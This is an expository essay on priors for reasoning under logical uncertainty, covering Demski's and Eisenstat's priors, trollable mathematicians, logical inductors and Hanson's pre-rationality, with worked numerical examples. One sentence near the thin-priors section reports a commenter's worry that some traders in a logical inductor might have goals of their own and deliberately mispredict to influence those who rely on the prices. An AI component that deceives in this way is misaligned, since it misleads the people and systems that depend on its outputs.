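Demski (2009), in *prior over assertions*, an early sketch posted to an online discussion group, asked whether his prior was equivalent to the universal prior. In 2012 he encoded bit strings as sentences and compared his prior with a variant of the universal prior whose programs may print bits in any order and are thrown out if they contradict themselves. He conjectured that the two are exponentially equivalent, meaning that each is at least a constant times some fixed power of the other. This would be a much weaker relation than the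 one between two universal machines, where switching machines adds at most a constant number of bits to the total loss. If the power is 3, one prior could lose three thousand bits on data where the other loses a thousand, and the gap could keep growing with more data.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* presents a version of the prior that draws programs instead of sentences. The paper's author developed it with Demski and Benja Fallenstein. The process feeds random bits to a universal machine, reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences, and accepts or rejects the whole list. A short program can then add infinitely many sentences in one step. But the pre-prior is again a measure on programs, and it depends on the choice of machine.

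### Learning that something is always true

Demski points out a defect in his own prior. The probability of a general claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", doesn't go to 1 as we check instance after instance and find them all true. This is because a theory in first-order logic can contain every instance we can name and also the sentence "there is an exception", where the exception is an object without a name.

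Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, worked out what a prior needs in order to avoid this. Their construction uses models, which are interpretations of the language that make every sentence either true or false. They use only models in which every true claim that something exists has a named example. They list all the sentences that are true in at least one such model, choose a model for each sentence in which it is true, and give the i-th model the weight 1/(i(i+1)), so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the models in which it is true.

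This prior meets two conditions. The Cournot condition, as Hutter and colleagues call it, is that every sentence on the list has a positive probability. The Gaifman condition is that the probability of a general claim equals the limit, as n grows, of the probability that its first n instances are all true. They prove that the probability of every general claim on the list can approach 1, given enough instances, if and only if the prior meets both conditions. Without the Gaifman condition, a general claim could have a probability of 0.20 while the probability that its first n instances are all true falls toward 0.25. As more instances are observed, the claim's probability would then approach only 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. The Gaifman condition requires the limit to be 0.20 instead of 0.25, so the claim's probability approaches 1.

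But this gives some consistent sentences a starting probability of zero. For example, if a language has only one name, "a", and one property, the sentence "a has the property but something else doesn't" is consistent, but every model of it contains an object without a name. It therefore starts at zero, and the reasoner can never come to believe it, just as Carol could never believe in the two-headed coin. Whoever chooses the prior has to choose between leaving room for nameless objects and letting the reasoner learn every general claim.

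The pre-prior also has more influence here than in Demski's process. When Demski draws A first, B is still undecided, but here the model chosen for A gives every other sentence a truth value too. If A is first on the list and its chosen model makes B false, not-B starts with a probability of at least 1/2, wherever B comes on the list. The two conditions don't determine the order of the list or the choice of models, and Hutter and colleagues don't claim that they do. Given probabilities for a few sentences, they recommend the distribution that matches them and departs least from the prior. They say that "as uninformative as possible" has meaning only relative to a prior.

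The construction isn't an algorithm either, since no program can decide which sentences have models. Hutter and colleagues also describe a procedure that takes the sentences one at a time and divides the probability of each case between the next sentence and its negation. It has the same problem, because it must give contradictory cases probability zero.

### How to troll a mathematician

A reasoner with limited computing power can avoid logical omniscience by starting with a computable prior that gives some theorems a probability below 1, and updating it by Bayes' rule when someone finds a proof. But Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a troll who presents only valid proofs, but chooses which ones, can push the reasoner's probability for an unsettled sentence up and down as far and as often as he likes.

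The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant. It assumes that the prior is computable, follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and doesn't give any theorem probability zero. Let A be a sentence the reasoner is unsure of. Some theorem B must have probability at most 1/2 given A. Otherwise, every theorem would have probability above 1/2 given A and every refutable sentence would have probability below 1/2, so a program could tell theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible in arithmetic.

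The troll searches for such a B and shows the reasoner a proof of "if A then B", which is a theorem because B is. This rules out the cases where A is true and B is false, which make up at least half of A's probability. It rules out none of the cases where A is false, so the odds of A fall by at least half. If A started at 80%, or 4 to 1, its odds are now 2 to 1 or lower. The updated prior still meets all the assumptions, so the troll can repeat this with another theorem. Ten such proofs bring the odds down to 1 to 256 or lower. To push A back up, the troll does the same to not-A.

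Demski compares this to the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls, each the same size as the original. Someone who finds this hard to believe may come to doubt the axiom.

A better pre-prior doesn't help, because the argument covers every computable prior that meets the assumptions. Demski's own prior avoids the problem only because it isn't computable. It already gives every theorem probability 1, so a proof never changes its probabilities. Updating on "A is provable" instead of on A doesn't help either. Demski shows that this changes which sentences the troll can manipulate, but the troll can still make the probabilities of some sentences swing forever.

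Even if we only care about sentences that will eventually be proved or refuted, the troll can make the reasoner almost certain of something false until that happens. Demski is less concerned about real trolls than about mathematicians who mislead themselves by happening to look at proofs in an unlucky order. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* makes this worry more serious by showing that the individual proofs don't have to be powerful. If they multiply the odds by 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on, each has less effect than the last, but after n proofs the odds have still fallen by a factor of n + 1.

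### Eisenstat's prior

Someone discussing the result with Demski suggested that the reasoner was ignoring how the evidence had been selected. If a person hands you only blue balls from a pit, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether he is picking them at random. Sam Eisenstat's solution, which Demski wrote up in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, takes the selection into account in a simple way.

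Eisenstat keeps Demski's process but makes two changes. The first is to reject a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", which a program can check with a truth table. If it takes a clever proof to show that two sentences conflict, both can stay until that proof is announced. This change makes the prior computable to any desired accuracy. The second is to treat the random sequence as the order in which truths are announced. When someone proves S, the reasoner updates on "the next sentence announced is S" instead of just on S.

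In the urn with nine balls, learning only that "if A then B" is true lowers the probability of A from 64.7% to 55.2%. Learning that it was the first ball drawn lowers the probability only to 58.3%. The truth of "if A then B" is evidence against A, because the sentence is automatically true when A is false. Its being drawn first affects the probability of A only by ruling out some later draws. That isn't evidence of the same kind, because the first draw happens before anything about A is settled, and this ball had a one in nine chance of being picked.

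The protection against trolls comes directly from the pre-prior. Let μ(S) be the weight of S in the pre-prior. As long as the announcements so far contradict neither S nor its negation, S could be the next sentence drawn, and the chance of this is at least μ(S). The same applies to not-S. Therefore

μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not-S),

whatever the troll has announced. In the urn with nine balls, A always stays between 4/9 and 7/9 until it is settled, while B only has to stay between 1/9 and 8/9.

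For most sentences, this bound allows almost any probability. In one version of the grammar that Demski suggests, each digit in a symbol's number has a probability of 1/11, and so does the end of the number. A sentence that mentions predicate number 347 then has a weight of at most 1/11⁴, or one in 14,641, and usually far less. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn version of the argument, points out that this is unavoidable. Because the weights add up to 1, at most a hundred sentences can have a weight of 1/100 or more, and the bound allows the probability of any other sentence to fall below 1% or rise above 99%. The commenter finds it especially unnatural that the bound protects a few instances of a general claim and not the rest, when they all seem essentially the same.

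The swings can't go on forever, because Eisenstat's prior also converges, even on sentences that nobody ever settles. The limit depends only on which sentences are eventually announced, not their order. The proof picks a finite set of sentences with enough weight that the process would almost certainly draw S or not-S before anything outside the set. A finite set has only finitely many combinations of truth values, so at some point the announcements have ruled out every combination they ever will, and later theorems have almost no effect on S. In one commenter's version of the proof, if S has a weight of 0.01, the set must contain 99.99% of the total weight to keep the chance of drawing an outside sentence first below 1%. It must contain even more for a lighter sentence, so the sentences with the weakest bounds may also take the longest to converge.

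Another commenter calls the method "a bit cheaty", because the reasoner never learns anything about the troll. After a hundred announcements chosen to make A look false, she still expects the next one to come from the same fixed distribution. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still describes logical induction as the gold standard. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* tries to extend Eisenstat's approach from drawing sentences to drawing programs, and finds that the calculation may then fail. To approximate the probability of S, one needs to know a time by which S or not-S will almost certainly have appeared. Even when the process draws just one program, it may be impossible to know such a time in advance.

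The bound that limits the troll also limits how far proofs chosen without any intent to manipulate can move a probability. Suppose Ann's pre-prior gives an independent sentence S a weight of 0.9, and Bob's gives not-S a weight of 0.9. Even if they read every theorem that follows from the axioms, in any order, Ann's probability for S will never fall below 90%, and Bob's will never rise above 10%. Both probabilities converge, but to different limits, whereas with universal priors, enough data from a computable source would almost certainly have brought their predictions together.

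## What a logical inductor starts from

A logical inductor's pre-prior is a set of weights on traders, which gain or lose money as proofs come in. It does not have the kind of distribution over sentences that keeps Ann above 90% and Bob below 10%. The effect of the weights wears off on sentences that someone eventually proves or refutes, but two logical inductors with the same axioms can disagree forever about independent sentences.

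### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues picture a reasoner filling in a spreadsheet, one column a day. Column n holds the probabilities she assigns to sentences on day n, and she must buy or sell shares in any sentence using its probability as the price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 75% means a price of 75 cents. Meanwhile, a deductive process, such as a program that searches for proofs, releases a growing list of theorems.

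A trader is a program that produces a strategy for each day n. The strategy determines how many shares to buy or sell given the prices so far. The trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n³.

A world assigns true or false to every sentence while respecting the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The worlds plausible on day n are those in which all the theorems released by then are true. A trader's cash and shares have a definite value in each of these worlds. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

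For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 100, the trader has risked about $50 by then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day without risk, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the axioms neither prove nor disprove. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B, and a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

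De Finetti's classic argument for the laws of probability has a stricter requirement, that nobody can construct a set of bets on which the reasoner is sure to lose. A bookmaker who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can construct such a set, so only a logically omniscient reasoner meets the requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader can inflict unlimited losses on the reasoner.

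Traders must also respond to prices continuously. Some sentences refer to their own prices, such as one that is true exactly when its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy this sentence below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above would trade at every price. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at another must have a price in between at which it does neither.

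### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one.

1. **List the traders.** No program can tell in general which other programs are efficient. The list therefore pairs every Turing machine with every polynomial time limit. If a machine hasn't produced a valid strategy within its limit, it makes no trade that day. Every efficient trader appears at least once. Trader k may not trade before day k.
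2. **Cap the losses.** Each trader gets a separate copy for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars. The algorithm scales down any trade that would take a copy beyond its budget in some plausible world. For instance, if a copy with a $2 budget has already lost $1.50 in some world, and its next trade could lose another $2 there, the copy makes only a quarter of that trade. If the original trades would have used up the whole budget, the copy stops for good.
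3. **Combine them.** A "trading firm" makes all the copies' trades at once, after multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2^−(k+b). These weights add up to 1. The most the firm can lose is the sum of b × 2^−(k+b) over all copies, which is $2.
4. **Set the prices.** A "market maker" looks for prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever world is the real one.

The last step applies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a function that adjusts prices. Given any prices for the sentences the firm might trade, the function adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), then cuts off the results at 0 and 1. By the theorem, this function leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any world.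 The exact prices may be irrational, so the market maker searches through rational ones until it finds some that are close enough.

The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1. Suppose some copy of a trader gains g dollars in a plausible world. The firm gets 2^−(k+b) × g from this and loses at most $2 on everything else, so 2^−(k+b) × g − 2 < 1, and

g < 3 × 2^(k+b).

Every copy's gains are limited in this way. An efficient trader that exploited the market would need only a finite budget, so its copy with a large enough budget would make the same trades and have unlimited gains. That contradicts the limit, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

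### The free choices

Suppose the list had only two traders, and both trade only A. At price p, one of them buys 0.8 − p shares and the other buys 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. If the first has weight 1/2 and the second 1/4, the firm's total demand is zero at 60 cents. Swapping their places on the list changes that price to 40 cents.

The market maker doesn't have to find that price exactly. On day 2 it may let the firm gain up to 25 cents, so with the original order any price between about 19 and 95 cents is allowed. Which of these it picks depends on the sequence in which it tries prices. With the tolerance for day 20, about a millionth of a dollar, the same order would force the price to within a few millionths of 60 cents.

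There can also be several exact fixed points. Suppose the only trader buys p − 0.5 shares when the price is p dollars, so it buys above 50 cents and sells below. Prices of $0, $0.50 and $1 are then all fixed points.

| Choice | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Order of the traders | Which strategies weigh most and which may start first |
| Weights | How fast influence falls along the list |
| Formal language and the class of traders | Which sentences have prices and which patterns the market has to learn |
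| Order in which theorems arrive | Which worlds are plausible on a given day, and so how much of their budgets traders have left |
| Fixed point and order of search | Which of the acceptable prices becomes the day's probability |

The proof works with any positive computable weights that keep the total of the firm's possible losses finite, not only 2^−(k+b). For example, 1/(k(k+1)) could replace 2^−k. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the method would work with traders limited to linear time, though the resulting market would not have all the same properties.

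The traders' weights fall much more steeply than weights typically do in Solomonoff induction. A universal machine could give as many as a thousand hypotheses codewords of about ten bits, and so weights of about 2⁻¹⁰. A trader's weight depends on its place in the list rather than the length of its code, so the thousandth trader has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Repeating a trader later in the list adds little to its weight, because all the places after the kth have the same total weight as the kth alone.

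### From place 10 to place 30

With a budget of $1, a trader in tenth place has a weight of 2⁻¹¹, or 1 in 2,048. In thirtieth place it would have 2⁻³¹, or about 1 in 2.1 billion, which is smaller by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If the trader in place k had weight 1/(k(k+1)) instead, the same move would reduce its weight by a factor of only about 8.5.

Suppose the trader has found a pattern in the theorems. Whenever the next theorem in the pattern is underpriced by at least ten cents, the trader buys one share and waits for the proof. By the bound above, its gains from tenth place stay below 3 × 2¹¹ = $6,144, so this can happen fewer than 61,440 times. From thirtieth place, the limit is about 64 billion times, and the trader misses the first 29 days instead of the first nine. In both cases the underpricing happens only finitely often. If it continued forever, the trader's gains would grow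 without limit, and so would any fixed fraction of them, including a two-billionth.

The delay is much shorter if the trader reinvests. The budget rule lets a copy stake its original budget plus whatever it has gained in every plausible world. A trader that stakes nearly everything on theorems priced at 50 cents roughly doubles its money with each proof. It can double about 12 times before reaching the limit from tenth place, and about 32 times from thirtieth. With the million-fold handicap, the trader then needs only 20 more mispriced theorems, just as a codeword 20 bits longer allows 20 more bits of regret in a Bayesian mixture.

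These figures limit how often the market makes mistakes, but not when it makes them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take any theorem and any level below 100%, such as 99%, and give a day after which the theorem's probability stays above that level. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. It would search for a proof while checking, for each level, whether the sentence's probability failed to stay above that level after the day the function gave. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the probability of a sentence with no proof stays below some level short of 100%.

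Within these limits, every logical inductor learns the same efficiently recognisable patterns, whatever its pre-prior. Suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Running the program on input n proves that it prints one of the three for that input, but this may take far longer than n days. The probability that the inductor gives this statement on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying such statements at a profit. If no efficient method predicts certain far-off digits of π, the inductor learns to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

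### Why the weights are not a prior over traders

The weights on traders add up to 1, like the weights in a prior, but traders aren't rival explanations. One may be right about the digits of π and another about slow programs, and the market needs both.

The difference shows when no single hypothesis is right about everything. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence is 1, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Hypothesis E predicts every even bit correctly and gives 0 and 1 equal probability at each odd bit. Hypothesis H somehow predicts every odd bit correctly, and most of the even bits too, but at every fourth even bit it gives 0 a 90% probability.

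In each stretch of eight bits, H gains a factor of 2⁴ = 16 on E from the odd bits and loses a factor of 10 at the bad even bit, so the ratio of H's weight to E's grows by a factor of 1.6. If the two start with equal weights, H has about 99% of the posterior after 80 bits. The mixture then assigns a probability close to 90% to a 0 at every fourth even bit, and further data never correct this. Bayes' rule is working correctly, because H has the lower total loss.

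Adding a repaired version of H that also predicts that the even bits are 1 would solve the problem. Its weight relative to H's would grow tenfold in every stretch, so it would overtake H within ten stretches even if it started with a billionth of H's weight. Solomonoff's class of hypotheses is large enough to contain such repairs for its computable members. When the universal prior gets such a pattern right, it is because its class is closed under these repairs, not because of how it combines hypotheses.

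A market would not need the repaired version. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the sentences could be about the bits of a webcam image, so we can let traders bet on this sequence. A trader that can predict only the even bits buys "this bit is 1" whenever the price is low, and gains 90 cents each time the price is 10 cents. Its total gains must stay below 3 × 2^(k+b), no matter which other traders are on the list or how well they predict the odd bits, so the prices of the even bits must become accurate. This guarantee depends on the trader's own weight, whereas in the mixture E's weight didn't help once H had overtaken it.

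### Any finite run of early beliefs

The algorithm's weights determine its early prices, but the criterion puts no limits on those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, one could set every probability in a logical inductor to zero on the 23rd day and it would still be a logical inductor.

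Suppose two markets agree from day 1,000 on, and some trader exploits the first. We can build a trader that exploits the second by running the same program but giving it the first market's prices for the first 999 days in place of the second's. From day 1,000 on, it makes the same trades at the same prices as the original. The two traders' gains therefore never differ by more than a fixed amount, and since the original's gains are unlimited, the new trader's are too.

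This freedom is greater than the freedom to choose a universal machine. The machine V, built to predict a chosen bit after chosen data, still defined a single prior, so all its forecasts had to be consistent with one another. But someone could fill in the first trillion columns of the spreadsheet at random, contradictions included, then use the algorithm for the rest, and the result would still be a logical inductor. Being a logical inductor is therefore no reason to trust the beliefs of any particular day. Any justification for the early prices has to come from something else, such as the algorithm and its weights.

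### What the limit allows

Every logical inductor's probabilities converge. If the price of A kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting probabilities, written P∞, obey the laws of probability and assign 1 to theorems and 0 to refutable sentences.

If A is independent, P∞(A) lies strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0 because, if the price went to 0, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, ending up with infinitely many shares. Worlds in which A is true always remain plausible, and in those worlds the shares would have unlimited value.

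Garrabrant and colleagues also show how close to 0 or 1 an independent sentence can get. Let κ(A) be the length of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal machine print A. Then there is a positive constant C such that, for every independent A,

C × 2^−κ(A) ≤ P∞(A) ≤ 1 − C × 2^−κ(A).

"Logical Induction" calls these limits Occam bounds because they allow more extreme probabilities for more complicated sentences. Changing the universal machine changes only C, but the theorem gives no value for C. If κ(A) is 10, the bound keeps A's probability above about one in two thousand when C is 1/2, but only above about one in a trillion when C is a billionth. In Eisenstat's prior, the corresponding bound is just the sentence's weight in the pre-prior.

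### Two inductors that never agree

The Occam bounds leave a wide range for the limiting probability of an independent sentence S. The criterion doesn't narrow this range to a single value, so inductors on the same axioms can disagree about S even in the limit. We can show this by adapting the method that Garrabrant and colleagues use to prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives another logical inductor.

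Take any logical inductor P and define a new market Q, which multiplies the odds of S by nine. On each day, for every sentence A,

Q(A) = (9 × P(A and S) + P(A and not-S)) / (9 × P(S) + P(not-S)).

If P gives S a limiting probability of 50%, Q gives it 90%. Q still gives theorems a limiting probability of 1. It remains to show that no efficient trader exploits Q.

Suppose a trader buys one share of A at the price Q(A). We match this with a four-part trade at P's prices. We buy nine shares of "A and S" and one share of "A and not-S", and we sell 9 × Q(A) shares of S and Q(A) shares of not-S. By the definition of Q, the sales bring in exactly what the purchases cost.

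For example, let P(S) and P(not-S) both be 0.5, let P(A and S) be 0.1 and let P(A and not-S) be 0.4. Then Q(A) = 1.3/5 = 0.26. The trader pays 90 cents plus 40 cents for its purchases, or $1.30 in total. It also receives $1.30 from selling 2.34 shares of S and 0.26 shares of not-S at 50 cents each. The table shows the trader's gain in each kind of world.

| World | One share of A bought from Q | Matching trade with P |
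|---|---|---|
| S true, A true | $0.74 | $6.66 |
| S true, A false | −$0.26 | −$2.34 |
| S false, A true | $0.74 | $0.74 |
| S false, A false | −$0.26 | −$0.26 |

The matching trade gains nine times as much as the original trade if S is true and the same amount if S is false. These factors are the same every day, so they also apply to the trader's total gains. If those totals have a lower limit but no upper limit against Q, the same is true of the matching trades against P. Any trader that exploits Q could therefore be converted into one that exploits P, but no trader can exploit P.

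The formula can fail in two ways. The denominator may be zero on some early days, and on any day P may still price "A and S" above S, even though it can't be more probable, so the formula may give a price above $1. Garrabrant and colleagues fix the same problems for conditional probabilities, and their fixes also work here. They replace the prices on the finitely many days when the denominator is zero, which the previous theorem allows. They also cap prices at $1 and have the matching trader stop buying at that price, since nobody profits from a share bought for $1.

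We can replace nine by any positive rational number, so there are logical inductors whose limiting probability for S is as close to 0 or 1 as we like. The Occam bounds therefore can't use one value of C for all inductors, because for any proposed value, some inductor gives S a limiting probability below the bound.

The argument constructs Q from P's prices, not from a new set of trader weights, so it doesn't show that changing the weights can produce every such limit. Giving a large weight to a trader that buys S whenever it costs less than 99 cents isn't enough. As other traders sell to it, its possible losses grow in the worlds where S is false, and these worlds always remain plausible. Its copies run out of budget one after another, starting with those that have the most weight. In Demski's process, the weight on S never runs out.

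### Domination of the universal prior

A logical inductor can also predict data. Add symbols b₁, b₂, … to the language, with no axioms about them, and let bₙ stand for "the nth bit is 1". For a string x, let P∞(x) be the limiting probability that the bits begin with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for some positive constant C,

P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every string x,

where M is the universal prior. As a predictor, P∞ therefore loses at most log₂(1/C) bits more than M on any data. Again, the theorem doesn't give the value of C.

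The proof uses a series of traders, numbered by k, that compare prices with rising approximations to M. Trader k spends at most $1 in total, and buys shares in a string only when they cost less than a fraction 1/(2(k+1)) of what M implies they are worth. If P∞ didn't dominate M, each trader would find enough bargains to spend at least 50 cents, and its shares would be worth at least k + 1 dollars on average according to M, so they must be worth that much for at least one sequence of bits. The axioms don't rule out any sequence, so trader k could gain at least k dollars in some plausible world. For a large enough k, that is more than a logical inductor allows. Since each trader watches every string, the low weights of traders far down the list don't weaken the bound.

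M doesn't dominate P∞. The counterexample uses sequences that assign a bit to every program: 0 if the program halts and prints 0, 1 if it halts and prints 1, and either bit otherwise. No computable sequence meets these conditions. But a program can list them, and they are consistent, so P∞ gives a positive probability to all of them holding at once.

M gives probability zero to the sequences that meet the conditions. If it gave them positive probability, we could pick a finite set of opening strings after which most of M's weight was on such sequences. We could then compute one by choosing each bit according to where most of that weight lay, but no such sequence is computable. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that, for the same reason, M gives probability zero to sequences that encode complete extensions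 of arithmetic, while P∞ gives them positive probability.

This is consistent with M's dominance over every semicomputable semimeasure, because P∞ isn't one. A program can approximate P∞ by running the algorithm for more and more days, but the approximations may fall as well as rise. So a pre-prior on traders can produce a broader prior over data than any universal prior, though only after infinitely many days.

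### Thin logical priors

Convergence helps a reasoner who can wait and then use her latest beliefs. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen describes a reason for an agent to keep acting on its early beliefs. He starts with counterfactual mugging, a puzzle we can state using a digit of π. Suppose someone who reliably predicts your behaviour offers you a deal about the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit. If the digit is 1, he asks you for $100. If it is 0, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid the $100 had the digit been 1.

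On an early day, you give each value a 50% chance, so a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Later you learn that the digit is 1, and paying now looks like a loss of $100. An agent that acts on its latest beliefs will refuse, so its earlier self has a reason to commit it in advance to paying. Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the agent cares about, because it stops giving weight to worlds where the digit is 0.

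The agent can avoid the conflict in the case of an ordinary coin by choosing its whole policy according to a fixed prior that it never updates on what it observes. If the coin is replaced by a digit of π, it is unclear which beliefs to hold fixed, because the agent has to think for longer to work out what its policies would lead to and may learn the digit in the process.

Benson-Tilsen considers a logical inductor that starts without axioms and is then conditioned on enough of arithmetic to define the digit. On day 10, its conditional probability for 0 is around 50% at best. On day 10¹⁰⁰, roughly speaking, the probability is close to 0 or 1, although the condition is the same, because the traders have done the calculation in the meantime. After that, there is no reliable way to find out what probability the inductor would assign if the calculation had come out differently. Garrabrant and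 colleagues describe the way their inductor updates as not very transparent.

The open problem is to find a "thin" prior. It should be computable, and we should be able to calculate it more precisely without adding new logical facts. It should also contain enough information about the consequences of policies to choose between them, and use the results of calculations when they are supplied explicitly. The prior can include some logical knowledge from the start, because only facts learned later cause the conflict. Benson-Tilsen compares this to finding a maximum-entropy prior in ordinary probability, which includes the given information and nothing more. He also thinks a good thin prior might depend partly on human judgement, in which case mathematics alone could not identify it.

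Benson-Tilsen distinguishes a thin prior from a "small" one, a finite set of beliefs that the agent computes once and then uses to decide which calculations to run next. A small prior is stable in a fairly trivial sense, but all we could say about an agent that uses one is that it does whatever seemed best at one moment. He would still accept a small prior if it could learn from later calculations and people understood it well enough.

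A commenter on the post thinks the hidden updating also matters for belief, apart from action, because some traders might have goals of their own and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relies on the prices. The commenter doesn't expect anyone to find the correct thin prior through mathematics either, but thinks it should be possible to find one that isn't actively bad.

Early prices permanently affect the decisions of an agent that always acts on its day-10 beliefs. In the deal about π, paying is the better policy only if the day-10 probability of 0 is above 1/101, about 1%. An agent that assigns 50% on day 10 will always pay, and one that assigns 0.5% will always refuse. Since any finite run of a logical inductor's early beliefs can be replaced, there are logical inductors with each of these day-10 probabilities that agree on every sentence from day 11 on.

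## Hanson's pre-priors: beliefs about where a prior came from

If a reasoner's starting beliefs can affect its conclusions forever, it matters how the reasoner got them. Hanson borrows an example from the philosopher William Talbott, in which a person convinced that fleas sing learns that an experimenter altered their brain to give them odd beliefs. Keeping the belief seems irrational, even though it may break no law of probability. Hanson thinks genes and upbringing raise the same problem when they give people different priors.

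Economists usually assume that everyone has the same prior, whereas subjectivists let coherent people start from any prior. Robert Aumann wrote that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only," as quoted in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people's utilities are personal but not that their probabilities are.

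In his later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson describes a surprising consequence of the assumption. Suppose Ann thinks a car is five years old, and tells Bob she expects his estimate tomorrow to be too high. If they are ideal Bayesians with a common prior, Bob will take her warning into account, and Ann can't still expect his estimate to be too high. Real people often still expect to disagree, so either they are irrational or they have different priors. Hanson therefore wanted an argument about whether rational priors can differ.

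### Adding priors to the states

A standard model starts with a finite list of states, each of which specifies every relevant fact. An agent's prior gives each state a probability, and information rules some states out. For example, the states might be a good harvest and a bad one, and Ann's prior might give the good harvest a probability of 60%.

That 60% is part of the description of the model and is the same in every state, so there is no event "Ann's prior is 40%" to which anyone could assign a probability. Everyone is certain of everyone else's prior, certain that the others are certain, and so on. Ann can be unsure about the harvest, but the model can't represent her wondering whether she might have been born with a different prior.

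Hanson gets around this by putting the model inside a larger one. Each state of the larger model, which he calls a pre-state, specifies an ordinary state and each person's prior. If there are two possible harvests, and Ann and Bob each have two possible priors, there are eight pre-states. A pre-prior is a probability distribution over these pre-states.

Hanson imagines a "pre-agent" for each person, who holds these beliefs before learning who gets which prior. Nobody has ever been in this position, but the pre-agent's beliefs represent what the actual person considers reasonable to think about the process that produced the priors, whether genetic, cultural or something else.

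### The pre-rationality condition

Let p_A and p_B be the priors that Ann and Bob actually have, and let q_A be Ann's pre-prior in Hanson's sense. Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is that for every ordinary event E,

q_A(E | Ann has p_A and Bob has p_B) = p_A(E).

Ann's prior must be what she would get by starting from q_A and learning which priors she and Bob received. This must also hold for the other priors she might have received. The same condition applies to Bob, with his own q_B, which may differ from q_A.

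Suppose Ann and Bob are siblings, and a gene makes each of them either an optimist, who assigns a 60% probability to a good harvest, or a pessimist, who assigns it 40%. The condition then fixes the following probabilities of a good harvest.

| Ann's gene | Bob's gene | According to q_A | According to q_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Optimist | 60% | 60% |
| Optimist | Pessimist | 60% | 40% |
| Pessimist | Optimist | 40% | 60% |
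| Pessimist | Pessimist | 40% | 40% |

In the q_A column, the probability depends only on Ann's gene, so once she knows her own prior, learning Bob's gives her no more information about the harvest. This follows from the condition, because p_B doesn't appear on its right-hand side.

Suppose Ann thinks that two independent coin flips assigned the genes, so that each row has probability 1/4. Under q_A, the overall probability of a good harvest is then 50%. By Bayes' rule, if the harvest is good, the probability that Ann got the optimist's gene is (1/2 × 0.6)/0.5 = 60%, while the probability that Bob did is still 50%. Ann must therefore believe that her coin flip was correlated with the harvest and that her brother's was not, while Bob must believe the reverse.

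Bob's prior can be informative if it is correlated with Ann's. Suppose the siblings have the same gene 90% of the time. Before Ann knows either gene, learning that Bob is an optimist raises her probability of a good harvest from 50% to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58%. But once she learns that she is an optimist, her probability is 60% whether Bob is an optimist or a pessimist. Hanson says that each agent must believe other people's priors are correlated with the truth only to the extent that they are correlated with the agent's own prior.

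### Why agreement about origins leads to a common prior

Ordinary genetics gives Ann no reason to think that her gene is correlated with the harvest. If she accepts that the two are uncorrelated, all four rows in her column must contain the same number. But the condition requires two of them to contain the optimist's probability and two the pessimist's. Those probabilities would then have to be equal, so Ann's prior couldn't depend on her gene.

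A weaker assumption is enough. The second and third rows differ only in that Ann and Bob have exchanged genes. If Ann thinks a good harvest is equally probable in both, the two priors must give it the same probability. In *Why Common Priors*, a 2001 announcement of the result, Hanson says that two Bayesians must have the same prior if they believe that the process that produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's.

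If Ann's and Bob's columns had the same probability of a good harvest in the row that actually occurred, the condition would make their priors for a good harvest equal. So people who meet the condition but have different priors must have different pre-priors in Hanson's sense.

Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite or infinite. If they attribute the disagreement to their priors, each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a smaller universe only in situations where a smaller universe was more likely, and that the other's prior doesn't track the size of the universe in this way. Genetic differences can't justify these beliefs, because the laws of inheritance treat both astronomers alike and have no connection with the size of the universe.

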